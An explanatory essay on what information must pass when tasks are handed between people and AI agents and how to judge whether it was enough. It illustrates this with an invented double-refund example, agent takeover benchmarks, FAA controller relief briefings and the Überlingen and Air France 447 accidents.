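# Handoffs between humans and AI agents: what information must pass, and how to test whether it was enough

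## What a handoff must carry, and what "enough" means

A handoff is the transfer of an unfinished task, and of responsibility for it, from one person or system to another. Nurses, plant operators and air traffic controllers do this at every change of shift, often under the name "handover". A manager can now also give work to an AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. The agent may pass part of the work to another agent, and a person may have to take over when the agent gets stuck. The sender gives up the task, the receiver takes it on, and the handoff message is everything the sender passes on for that purpose, including speech, notes, logs, files, displays and alarms. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) count handovers among the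 most frequent sites of critical error in high-stakes work. They note that a hospital patient may miss a treatment or receive it twice because the next clinician got an incomplete account.

In an invented example of such an error, an online shop's AI support agent refunds a customer 500 dollars for a broken lamp he returned. Two days later he writes again because he doesn't see the money in his account. The agent can't query his bank, so it passes the case to a human colleague with a note: "The customer has not received his refund of 500 dollars. Please resolve." The note doesn't mention that the agent already sent the payment. If the colleague checks the payment ledger, she finds the transfer and tells the customer to wait. Otherwise, she pays him a second time. If colleagues check the ledger in 40 percent of cases and the shop never recovers a double payment, the omission costs an average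 of 0.6 × 500 = 300 dollars per case. If the shop's software instead opened the ledger automatically for every refund case, the same omission would cost nothing.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three customer-service systems in which an AI agent passes a conversation to a person. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce transfer the conversation history, while Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of what the agent attempted. The paper does not report that any of the three checks whether the person taking over has understood the case.

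### Who hands over to whom, and when

People have always handed tasks to other people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds three handoffs that involve AI: from a person to an agent, from an agent to another agent, and from an agent back to a person.

What a handoff message mostly contains depends on who is handing work to whom. A person who gives an agent a fresh task has little progress to report, so nearly everything depends on how well she states the goal and the limits. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines this kind of delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and points out that agents have more discretion than older software because they have to interpret vague, under-specified instructions. When an agent returns a half-finished job to a person, the person may know the goal perfectly well but have no idea what the agent has done.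 Handoffs between agents can fail in both ways, and they can form chains. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from management theory, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that if every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misreading of the original intent passes down the whole chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". This is a prediction about networks of agents, which they did not measure, but the mechanism is familiar in human organizations.

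The information that passes also depends on whether the handoff is planned or forced. In a planned handoff, the sender knows the transfer is coming, can prepare for it, and can often stay to answer questions. A forced handoff results from a fault, a limit or an emergency. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots had to fly the aircraft at once, without an explanation of the cause. After a forced handoff, the receiver has only what already exists, such as an instrument panel, a log or a folder of half-edited files. If the support agent had crashed right after paying the refund, it would have left no note, and the receiver would have had only the ledger.

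Language-model agents also hand work to themselves. A model can only take into account a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's record of instructions, tool calls and results grows with every step. The software company Docker explains in a guide to its own agent that work stops when the record outgrows the window, because the company running the model refuses requests that are too long. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Docker's agent does this by default when the record fills 90 percent of the window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds that the quality of a model's responses degrades as a conversation grows, which is another reason to keep the record short. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a documentation page from Britain's AI Security Institute, also lists cruder methods, such as deleting tool results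 and reasoning from the record or trimming it to a fixed percentage of its messages. After any of these, the model carries on from what remains, much as a new receiver would. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarization prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs". If the summary drops the refund, the agent that paid it may pay it again.

### What may need to pass

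The refund note was one sentence long. A full message for the same case could contain a good deal more.

| What may need to pass | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Goal and criterion of completion | The customer receives 500 dollars, once, and knows when to expect it |
| Constraints and authority | Nobody makes a second payment on an order unless a supervisor approves |
| Task state | The agent paid 500 dollars on Monday; the transfer is under way |
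| What the sender tried, and what failed | The agent asked the payment company to trace the transfer and got no reply |
| Reasons and plan | The lamp arrived broken; if the trace fails, cancel the first payment before making another |
| Uncertainties | The customer may have given a wrong account number |
| Time left | The shop has promised an answer by Thursday noon |
| Who is now responsible | The colleague, from the moment she accepts the case |

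The goal and the constraints make up the specification, the part of the message that covers what the sender wants, what counts as done and what the receiver must not do. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) say that developers of AI agents bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings, where nobody reviews them. They want the goal written down with success criteria and stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must give up control. They think the people who specify an agent should decide whether it keeps trying, and that leaving this decision out is a common source of runaway behavior. They also sort an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In one of their examples, an agent that coordinates hospital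 discharges may read a patient's chart without asking, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign the discharge order. The scheme rests on worked examples and the advice of two senior practitioners, and they have not yet tried it on a working system.

A constraint forbids an action until something else has happened, and it is easily weakened in a handoff. "Approval pending" could mean "wait" or "this is probably fine". In the experimental tasks of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), the source record for each blocked request therefore specifies who can resolve the problem, which actions are forbidden until then, and which fallback the receiver may use. For the refund, the record would name the supervisor, forbid the second payment, and allow a message telling the customer that a trace is under way.

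Task state is what is true of the work at the moment of transfer: what is done, under way, failed, blocked or unknown. It differs from the history of the work. A log of forty messages and tool calls shows that the agent paid on Monday, but the receiver has to find that entry and check that nothing later reversed it. Some items of state matter far more than others. Tomašev and colleagues call for the strictest controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, a deleted database or an email to an outsider. By the same reasoning, a sender short of time should mention the payment before the draft reply.

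The receiver may also need to know a statement's provenance, or where it came from. Bishop and colleagues contrast system records with human reports as sources for the sender. System records are precise and timestamped, but they contain only what someone set the system up to record. Human reports contain intent, strategy and expected next steps, but are prone to omission and faulty memory. "Refund not received" in the agent's note was the customer's statement. If the receiver mistook it for a ledger entry, a second payment would seem justified.

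A receiver can have all the facts and still not know what they mean or what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley describes situation awareness, a pilot's or operator's grasp of what is going on, at three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean for the goal, and foreseeing what comes next. Bishop and colleagues apply this to handovers with the example of a locked door. The receiver needs to know that the door is locked, that it blocks the current goal, and that she will soon need a particular key. In the shop, the fact is that 500 dollars left the account on Monday. This means the customer's refund is slow rather than missing, so the money will probably arrive without further action. A message that gives only the facts leaves the receiver to work out the rest. An experienced colleague can do that in a second, but a newcomer may not be able to do it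 at all.

### Why senders leave things out

People have to leave things out to communicate, so an omission need not be careless. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Speakers build on it without repeating it. They add to it through what Clark and Brennan call grounding, in which one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood, by nodding, repeating a number back, or making a sensible next move. They stop when they believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion is stricter for callers to directory enquiries, who repeat the telephone number they have been given, than for friends exchanging gossip, who rarely repeat anything.

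People also try to keep their joint effort low. In conversation, it often takes less effort to say something incomplete and let the listener ask than to compose a perfect sentence. In a written note, the sender can revise and the receiver can reread, but every extra line takes effort to write, and the sender can't see the receiver's confusion when a line is missing. People still tend to write briefly, even though the receiver can't ask for what was left out.

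Speakers adjust when they know a listener is new. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had people direct one partner, and then another, in arranging a set of unusual figures. The directors' descriptions of the figures began long and shrank to short references as common ground with the first partner grew. If the second partner had been a silent participant in that first conversation, the directors kept the short references. Otherwise, their references became less efficient again, even when the second partner had overheard everything and seen the figures. So the directors were keeping track of what they shared with each partner. A sender who writes for whoever is on duty next has no particular person whose shared knowledge they can track.

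Differences in rank can make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues write that in aviation and medicine, experienced people assume juniors know things they don't and so give under-specified requests, which the juniors hesitate to question. They expect something similar between AI agents, since a model trained to follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge one. But the theory of common ground only partly fits an AI sender. A model's note may omit the refund because the model treated it as obvious or because an earlier compaction had removed it, and the receiver cannot tell which from the note.

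### A definition of "enough"

If leaving things out is normal, a good message cannot be one that contains everything. It has to be one whose omissions do no harm. This can be made exact. Take a particular receiver, with particular tools and a particular amount of time. Let V(best) be the outcome to expect if this receiver continues the task with the best context available at the moment of transfer, and V(message) the outcome to expect with the message actually sent. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest loss one is willing to accept. The message has context sufficiency when

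V(best) − V(message) ≤ ε

and when the receiver is no more likely to take a forbidden action with the message than with the best context.

In the shop, the best context includes the ledger entry, and the expected loss with it is zero. The expected loss with the agent's note is 300 dollars, so the gap is 300 dollars. Suppose the shop tolerates a gap of 50 dollars. The expected loss is 500 dollars times the share of colleagues who do not check, so the same note would meet the tolerance if at least 90 percent of them checked. Even at 90 percent, the note would not be sufficient, because one colleague in ten would make a second payment without the supervisor's approval, and none would do so if they saw the ledger entry. Forbidden actions therefore need a separate condition, since the average loss can be acceptable even when a few receivers do something they have no authority to do.

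The "best available context" in the definition can be much more useful than a "complete record". *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 739 invented tasks that another model had begun. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9 percent of the tasks when given the full history of the earlier work, and on 85.3 percent when given a direct statement of the state it was supposed to reach. No sender in ordinary work has such a statement ready, so the higher figure is an upper limit rather than a fair target. But treating the full history as perfect information would make the standard much too low.

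The idea behind the definition dates to Fisher (1922). In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, he wrote that the purpose of statistics is to reduce a mass of data too large to grasp to a few quantities that keep all the relevant information. He called a statistic (a number calculated from a sample) sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds anything about the quantity one wants to estimate. If a coin comes up heads 62 times in 100 independent tosses, the count of 62 is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. Fisher also saw that relevance depends on the question. Someone who needs only the spread of a population can treat its average as irrelevant. Likewise, "paid on Monday" may be enough for the colleague to decide whether to pay again, but not how to apologize.

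Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, moved from estimating quantities to making decisions. He used a definition under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every possible decision problem, any expected loss achievable with B is also achievable with A. He connected this with a second relation, in which someone who has the result of A can imitate B by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. Blackwell proved that the second relation implies the first, and that the two are equivalent when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "paid" and "not paid". He left the general case open. The equivalence is now called Blackwell's theorem, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states for every decision maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

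The theorem implies that an ideal reader can never do better with a summary written from a log than with the log itself, because the summary contains nothing about the task that the log lacks. Blackwell's standard is far stricter than a handoff needs, because it covers all decisions and the colleague faces only one. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) loosens it by requiring only that one source of information guarantee some fraction of the value of another in any decision problem, which is similar to allowing a tolerance. Blackwell's standard is also too lenient in one respect, because it assumes that the reader can extract everything from a log of any length without effort, which real receivers can't do.

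### Why no message is sufficient in itself

In the takeover benchmark, how much a handoff message helps depends on which model receives it. Li, Maeda and colleagues compared the last part of the transcript with an equally long structured account of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. The structured account raised the score of at least one of six models on 536 of the 739 tasks, but raised all six scores on only 48. Receivers can also fail to use information in the message. In 19 of the tasks, the message recorded that the sender had already changed a customer's delivery address. Across 114 continuations from the structured account, two receivers changed it again. Adding "refund already paid" to the note would therefore lower the risk of a double payment but leave a small one.

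How the information reaches the receiver matters too. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models take over programming jobs from one another, with the earlier history supplied either directly in the receiver's context or as a log file to consult when needed. When the small model Qwen3.8-27B handed over to the stronger Kimi K3 about three quarters of the way through, Kimi solved 37.2 percent of the jobs with the history in its context and 50.4 percent with the log file. When Kimi handed over to Qwen at an early stage, Qwen solved 69.9 percent with the history in context and 56.6 percent with the log file. One explanation they offer is that a predecessor's reasoning can bias the receiver and carry unproductive assumptions forward. Having that reasoning in context may hurt a strong model taking over from a weak one but help a weak model taking over from a strong one.

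What the receiver can look up also changes the result, as the ledger did in the shop, but looking things up takes work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, call the extra work of finding out what the sender already knew "rediscovery cost". They interrupted coding agents and let others continue, some with only the files and some with a record or notes as well. The receivers with a record or notes needed 20 to 59 percent fewer steps at the median, while the share of problems solved changed less, and less evenly. So an omission can create extra work even when it misleads nobody. If checking the ledger takes five minutes, a shop whose colleagues always check it spends five minutes on every such case.

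The share of people who check also varies. Bishop and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors preparing for handover were more likely to rely on memory for facts that took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result. The 40 percent in the refund case would presumably be lower if logging in to the ledger were slow, and lower still on a busy afternoon. If the promised answer is due at noon on Thursday and the ledger takes fifteen minutes to reach, even a very careful colleague who starts at 11:50 has to rely on the note.

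## Air traffic controllers relieving one another

Air traffic controllers take over sectors from one another during the day, most often so that someone can take a break. A sector is the block of airspace under one controller or a small team. The aircraft keep moving while the two controllers talk, so the incoming controller can't make them wait, whereas the colleague who takes over the refund case can keep the customer waiting while she opens the ledger. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes each step of the exchange in an appendix to its rule book for controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (2026). The latest revision took effect on July 9, 2026.

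The appendix exists because, according to the FAA, controllers differ in what they pass on and how, often forget pertinent information, and run into major problems when they rely on memory without routines or reminders.

### The position relief briefing

The reliever first reviews the position on her own, before talking to the controller she is replacing. She follows a checklist and reads the status displays, which show the condition of the equipment and any special procedures or operating conditions. She listens to the radio exchanges, watches what her colleague is doing, and matches the aircraft on the screen, and those due to arrive, with their flight information. Then she tells him she is ready to talk. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller compares this review to the recorded weather and runway information that pilots listen to before they call a tower, so that nobody needs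 to read it to them.

The outgoing controller then briefs her in person. He explains anything abnormal that the status displays don't show, along with the weather, the traffic and anything else that needs discussion. He also tells her the communication status of every known aircraft, except at centers whose software already shows it. She asks questions until she understands the situation, and he has to answer them completely. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008), a study for the FAA, lists typical topics, including aircraft in holding patterns, agreements with neighboring controllers, aircraft handed to the next sector but still in this one, and aircraft released for departure that have not yet taken off. The reliever might not find this last group on the radar screen, because they are still on the ground.

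The reliever reads slowly changing facts from a display and hears about moving traffic from the outgoing controller. The FAA divided the information this way because a relief adds work at the moment it happens, and the agency wanted a complete transfer for as little extra work as possible. This only works if the displays are right, so the outgoing controller must make sure they show whatever he knows. He should record each item as soon as he can during his turn, before he forgets it, so that much of the handoff message is already recorded when the reliever arrives.

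Responsibility passes when the reliever states that she has the position and the outgoing controller releases it. He notes the time, then goes through the checklist, the displays and his written notes again and tells her about anything he missed. He also watches the traffic to see whether she needs help, and if she does, he provides it or calls someone. Meanwhile, she checks and updates what she has learned. He signs off only after these steps. Bailey and colleagues report that the outgoing controller usually watched for less than 30 seconds.

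The FAA holds both controllers equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing. The outgoing controller must give the briefing, and the reliever must make sure that it takes place and fully satisfies her, with every question resolved before she accepts the position. Making only one of them responsible would leave a gap, because the reliever can't ask about an aircraft waiting on the ground if she has never heard of it, and the outgoing controller can't tell whether she has understood him.

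The FAA has adjusted the list of topics over time. Its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) announced an amendment after several events in which controllers and aircraft lost communication. Its *Appendix D. Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) included the communication status of all known aircraft but, unlike the current edition, had no separate item for weather. The 2014 edition mentioned the checklist only for the preview and the final review. Since July 2026, both controllers have had to refer to the checklist, on paper or on a screen, during the briefing.

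### Errors in the first minutes

For decades, errors have been common soon after one controller relieves another, and a better briefing ought to prevent them. The FAA defines an operational error as one in which a controller's action or omission lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 such errors from June 2001 to June 2004, all at en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. More of these errors occurred in a controller's first ten minutes on position than in any other ten-minute interval. Earlier research had found the same pattern at towers and approach radar facilities, despite repeated attempts to improve the briefing.

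The pattern is hard to interpret, because the number of errors in an interval depends on how many controllers are on position during it. Every turn includes the first ten minutes, but only the longer ones reach the sixth ten-minute interval. Bailey and colleagues could not obtain data on how long controllers normally stay, and neither could an earlier team. In 1,375 of the errors, investigators recorded that a controller had failed to notice, understand or project what the radar display showed. Of these, 246 occurred in the first ten minutes and 114 in the sixth interval. If 46 percent of turns lasted through the sixth interval, the risk per minute would be the same in both. If nearly all of them did, the risk would be more than twice as high in the first ten minutes.

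Investigators named the briefing as a cause in 455 errors, or 23 percent of the total, but 71 of these occurred more than an hour after the controller took over. Only 37 of the 455 reports gave any detail about what had gone wrong with the briefing. One explanation, according to experts who advised Bailey and colleagues, is that investigators often recorded any departure from procedure, such as an unused checklist, even when it had nothing to do with the error. Controllers who expected punishment also had little reason to reveal what they had been thinking.

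The 37 detailed reports show that a controller, like some of the language models in the takeover benchmark, can receive the relevant fact and still make the error. About half of the reports concern the first ten minutes. In that period, the researchers counted nine cases in which the reliever did not use information from the briefing and five in which the briefing was incomplete. In the next ten minutes, they counted two cases of unused information and four of incomplete briefings. These numbers are far too small to establish a rate.

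Bailey and colleagues argue that a reliever needs a verbal briefing but that the briefing alone is not enough preparation. Their statistics support this less firmly than their examples do. They treated a failure to notice, understand or project the radar picture as an indirect sign that the reliever had not been mentally ready. Such a failure appeared in 318 of the 455 errors (70 percent) that investigators linked to the briefing. But it also appeared in 70 percent of all errors, so it does not distinguish an unprepared reliever from a controller who lost track of the traffic for some other reason.

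The error reports describe two kinds of transfer. In a replacement, one controller leaves and another takes over the work. In an assistance transfer, a controller with too much traffic gives part of the work to someone else and keeps the rest. Of 74 error reports that described the briefing, 61 involved a replacement and 13 involved assistance. The reports mention no outside time pressure in replacements. Assistance transfers were often rushed, typically because the busy controller asked for help late or a supervisor was slow to arrange it. The FAA instructs controllers not to rush a relief, but in these cases traffic was already becoming more than one person could safely handle, so the busy controller had a lot to explain and little time to do it.

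### Rebuilding the predecessor's plan

Bailey and colleagues adapted a model from researchers at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, to show what a reliever has to do beyond listening. The reliever starts with a static picture of how the sector normally looks, drawn from maps and her experience there. She updates this picture from the status displays. As she watches the radar and her colleague's actions, the picture becomes dynamic, and she forms guesses about what is going on. The verbal briefing lets her confirm or correct them.

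Next she has to work out her predecessor's plan. Suppose he has left two aircraft on crossing paths because he intends to turn one of them in eight minutes. The radar screen shows the two aircraft safely apart, and a list of traffic would describe both correctly, but neither includes the intended turn. She will know about it only if he mentions it or she infers it. Once she understands his plan, she projects the traffic forward to see what will happen if she follows it. If she finds a conflict he didn't mention, she points it out, and they decide whether to resolve it before or after the transfer. Finally, she adopts his plan or makes her own.

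In the model, a reliever who knows the sector well may take a shortcut. She compares the traffic with similar evenings she remembers, feels comfortable with it, and takes over without working out what her predecessor intended. This leaves a latent error, the model's term for an error that is present but has not yet had any effect. In the example, nothing looks wrong for eight minutes, and the outgoing controller, who watches for half a minute, has probably left by then.

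Bailey and colleagues call the model idealized and use it only as an illustration, but it fits the small set of 24 errors for which they had the fullest information. Of these, 18 involved a failure to foresee what the aircraft would do next, 14 a failure to understand the display, and 12 a failure to notice something on it. Some errors involved more than one of these failures. The length of a relief would not show whether someone took the shortcut, since controllers think at different speeds and some traffic is simple. The researchers therefore suggest simulator practice, where a reliever who prepares too little can experience the consequences.

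A checklist could also have an item for the plan. The FAA's steps require a traffic briefing but don't list the outgoing controller's intentions separately. One of the checklists in *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, which collects the practices of several air traffic services, includes "actual conflicts and planned solutions". That item would prompt the outgoing controller to mention the turn.

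### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided just below 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. In its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed what he had in front of him and what he lacked. The report gives times in UTC, two hours behind local time.

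Two controllers had started the night shift at 17:50. At about 21:15, one of them went to a lounge to rest, as was usual when traffic was light. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller then did both jobs and some of the duties of the supervisor, who had gone home. The FAA asks for extra care in a similar situation, which it calls combining positions.

Technicians had just begun work to change how the Zurich center divided its airspace. The work took away three things:

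- **Automatic matching of new radar targets.** From 21:18, the system no longer did this for the controller.
- **The visual conflict alert.** The radar display no longer warned him when two aircraft were about to come too close together. An audible alert remained.
- **The direct telephone lines to neighboring centers.** After 21:23, he had only a backup system that used the public telephone network, and it turned out to be faulty.

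The controller knew about some of this. The supervisor had told both men about the planned work, although they later said they had not known about the written instructions for it. Before the technicians started, the system manager briefed the controllers orally but did not mention the specific effects of disconnecting one of the computers. The controller himself agreed to the switch to the backup telephone, but the BFU records no comparable conversation about the visual alert. "Technicians are working on the radar system" accurately describes the task state, but it omits the consequence that mattered most to him, that the screen would not warn him of a conflict. Unless a display marks an alert as switched off, it looks the same as when the alert is working and there is no conflict.

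When his colleague went to rest, no one could have told the controller that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance to the airport at Friedrichshafen. He had to roll his chair to a second workstation and handle the Airbus on a different radio frequency. The center's manual required him to give such an approach "unrestricted attention" and to telephone Friedrichshafen with the aircraft's position. He tried to call seven times on the faulty backup system while the Boeing and the Tupolev approached each other at the same altitude.

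| Time (UTC) | What happened | What reached the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew called Zurich at 36,000 feet, the altitude that the Boeing had reached 21 seconds earlier | The call and the radar data, but no report from the Boeing that it had reached this altitude |
| 21:33:24 | An alert at the Karlsruhe center warned of the conflict | Nothing; Karlsruhe began calling 12 seconds later and failed to get through in eleven attempts |
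| 21:34:37 | The main telephone system was working again | Nobody told him that he could use it |
| 21:34:49 | He told the Tupolev's crew to descend | He had noticed the conflict himself |
| 21:34:56 | Collision-avoidance systems on board told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend | No report from either crew |
| 21:35:00 | A computer in Zurich issued an audible conflict alert | Nobody in the control room heard it |
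| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on the system's advice | He did not hear the message |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collided | |

The onboard systems work independently of controllers on the ground, so his instruction contradicted advice that he didn't know about. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system's advice was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed their system, and both aircraft descended. The BFU lists the Tupolev crew's decision as one of two immediate causes and criticizes the international rules on these systems as incomplete and partly contradictory.

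The other immediate cause was that air traffic control noticed the danger too late. The controller had the information he needed to see it. Both aircraft were visible on his main display, and also on the second display for almost three minutes before the collision. A more complete handoff would not have added their positions. He lacked time to look, and with the visual alert off, nothing on the screen would draw his attention to them.

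The best briefing at 21:15 could have included a warning that the visual alert was about to disappear and that the direct lines would follow, but not the Airbus or the fault in the backup telephone. With that warning, the second controller might have stayed in the room. Once he was in the lounge, he was out of earshot, and the first controller, already struggling with two workstations, would have had to telephone him to bring him back. The transfer happened once, at 21:15, with no later step at which the two would compare the new situation with the one they had discussed.

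The BFU placed much of the responsibility on the managers of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company. It found that they had failed to ensure that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

No one had told the neighboring centers about the work either, although Zurich's manual required coordination with them before it switched off the main telephone system. Karlsruhe's controllers saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and kept trying the direct line to Zurich, even with its priority button. They had a public telephone number for Zurich but no time to try it. They could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate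 first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

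## Air France 447: an autopilot that disconnected without saying why

Unlike the Zurich controller, who had agreed beforehand to one of the changes in his equipment, the pilots of Air France flight 447 had no notice that their autopilot would disconnect. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals apparently blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The engines had worked normally to the end, but the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

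France's civil aviation investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that searchers raised from the seabed 23 months after the accident. Three handoffs took place in under ten minutes: the captain left for his rest, the autopilot disconnected and left the two copilots to fly the aircraft, and the captain came back to help them. The copilot in the right seat was flying, while the one in the left seat monitored the instruments and dealt with faults.

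| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:01:58 | The captain left the cockpit |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected; the flying copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounded briefly, then again three seconds later |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display became correct again, at 223 knots |
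| 2:10:50 | The monitoring copilot began calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agreed, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returned; within seconds the speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying copilot pushed the nose down; the speeds became valid and the stall warning returned |
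| 2:14:28 | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea |

### The captain leaves for his rest

Air France put a third pilot on this flight so that the crew could take turns resting. According to the airline's manual, a relief pilot replaces the captain and makes the operational decisions, following any instructions the captain has left. The captain only implied that the copilot in the right seat had this role, and he did so before waking the other copilot. He never told the two of them together who was in command.

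The flying copilot gave the briefing while the captain listened. He mentioned the turbulence behind and ahead of them, the cloud they were in, the warm air that kept them from climbing much, and a failed data connection with the control center in Dakar. The captain supplied Dakar's radio frequencies when the copilot asked for them. The BEA judged that the relief crew had received the information such a briefing is meant to pass on.

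The captain left for his rest without giving the copilots a plan for crossing the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator that the aircraft was about to enter. The flying copilot, sounding anxious, had suggested several times that they climb above the cloud, but the captain did not settle the question. He could have stayed until they were through the zone, which would have delayed his rest by about 15 minutes, but most of the airline's captains rested at the same point in the flight.

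The investigators found no gap in the captain's briefing that would have changed later events if he had filled it. The most serious omission seems to be that he didn't say who was in command. The copilot in command had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The one who took the captain's seat had 4,479 hours and a management post in the airline's operations center. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot gradually took the lead, though neither of them said so. The BEA thinks that both probably knew who was formally in command, because the arrangement followed the manual. Saying it aloud might have helped them work together, but it would have given them no information about how to fly without speed readings.

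A warning about ice might have helped more. Other crews had lost their speed readings in ice crystals, and pilots had access to information about those incidents, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned the risk. If the captain had said "we may lose the speeds in here; if we do, hold the pitch and thrust," the copilots would have had the right procedure in mind eight minutes before they needed it. The BEA did not examine this possibility. It did find that the information about earlier incidents had not led crews to treat blocked sensors as a normal risk of cruising flight, so the captain may not have thought to give the warning.

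### What the autopilot's disconnection left unexplained

An airliner calculates its speed from the pressure of the air entering a forward-facing tube, called a Pitot probe, and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each supplying a separate speed measurement. If ice crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them, the pressure inside falls, and so does the speed reading, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In an example from the BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows only 97 knots, and its altitude reading drops by about 300 feet. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

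The aircraft's computers compare the three speeds and reject any that differs too much from the others. On flight 447, the flight-control computers rejected all three. The controls then switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", two sets of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back, but under alternate law the aircraft can stall and the pilots get only a warning. The Flight Safety Foundation says the system reacted as designed, but the crew had to work out the cause of the fault from its consequences.

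| What the computers had registered | What the copilots could see or hear | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The measured speeds had dropped suddenly and disagreed | An autopilot alarm and false speeds, but no message about the disagreement | The speeds were unreliable, and this was why the autopilot had disconnected |
| The controls had switched to alternate law | A message about the switch and lost protections | Pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft |
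| The automatic thrust control had disconnected | Messages and a repeated chime | The engines were giving less thrust than level flight required |
| Two speeds agreed again, so flight guidance could resume | Guidance bars that vanished and reappeared, with a small change in the mode display | The bars no longer aimed for the cruise altitude but for a climb |
| The angle at which the wings met the air | No direct display | How close the aircraft was to stalling |

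Three seconds after the disconnection, nothing on the central message screen pointed to the speed sensors. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.

The copilot responsible for flying took the controls at once. He corrected a roll to the right with large stick movements and pulled back abruptly, much too hard for that altitude. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague couldn't easily see the cause, because each pilot on an A330 has a small stick at his side, out of the other's view.

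The monitoring copilot read the messages aloud in no clear order. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but gave no target such as a pitch angle. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the monitoring copilot went back to looking for the fault. He switched his colleague's display to the third speed source, apparently to give him a valid reading. That source was still wrong and the original was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

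An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. One copilot pressed an illuminated button, possibly to silence the alert. The button that would have silenced the alert was next to it and unlit.

The ice also interfered with the stall warning. The warning's threshold depends on the measured speed, and the false low speeds raised it so far that the first warnings cut out early. The BEA calculated that the warning should have continued for several seconds, but the copilots heard two fragments, and the monitoring copilot asked what the sound was.

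The most useful missing message would have been a warning that all the speed readings were unreliable. The BEA lists the lack of a clear display of this among the factors that explain the accident. The warning would have saved little time, because the copilots noticed the loss of speed readings themselves after eleven seconds, and they still didn't call for the procedure that deals with it. It would mainly have shown them that one fault had caused all the others, since they probably took the stream of messages for a growing number of separate failures.

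Other crews' behavior suggests that even this would not have been enough. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Four of the crews failed to identify the problem as unreliable speeds. None of the 13 appears to have applied the unreliable-speed procedure, even the crews that did identify the problem. In a wider set of 17 events, some crews said they had seen no use for a procedure for "unreliable" speeds because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong. Air France's version required immediate action from memory only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, which pilots associated with hitting the ground rather than cruising at 35,000 feet.

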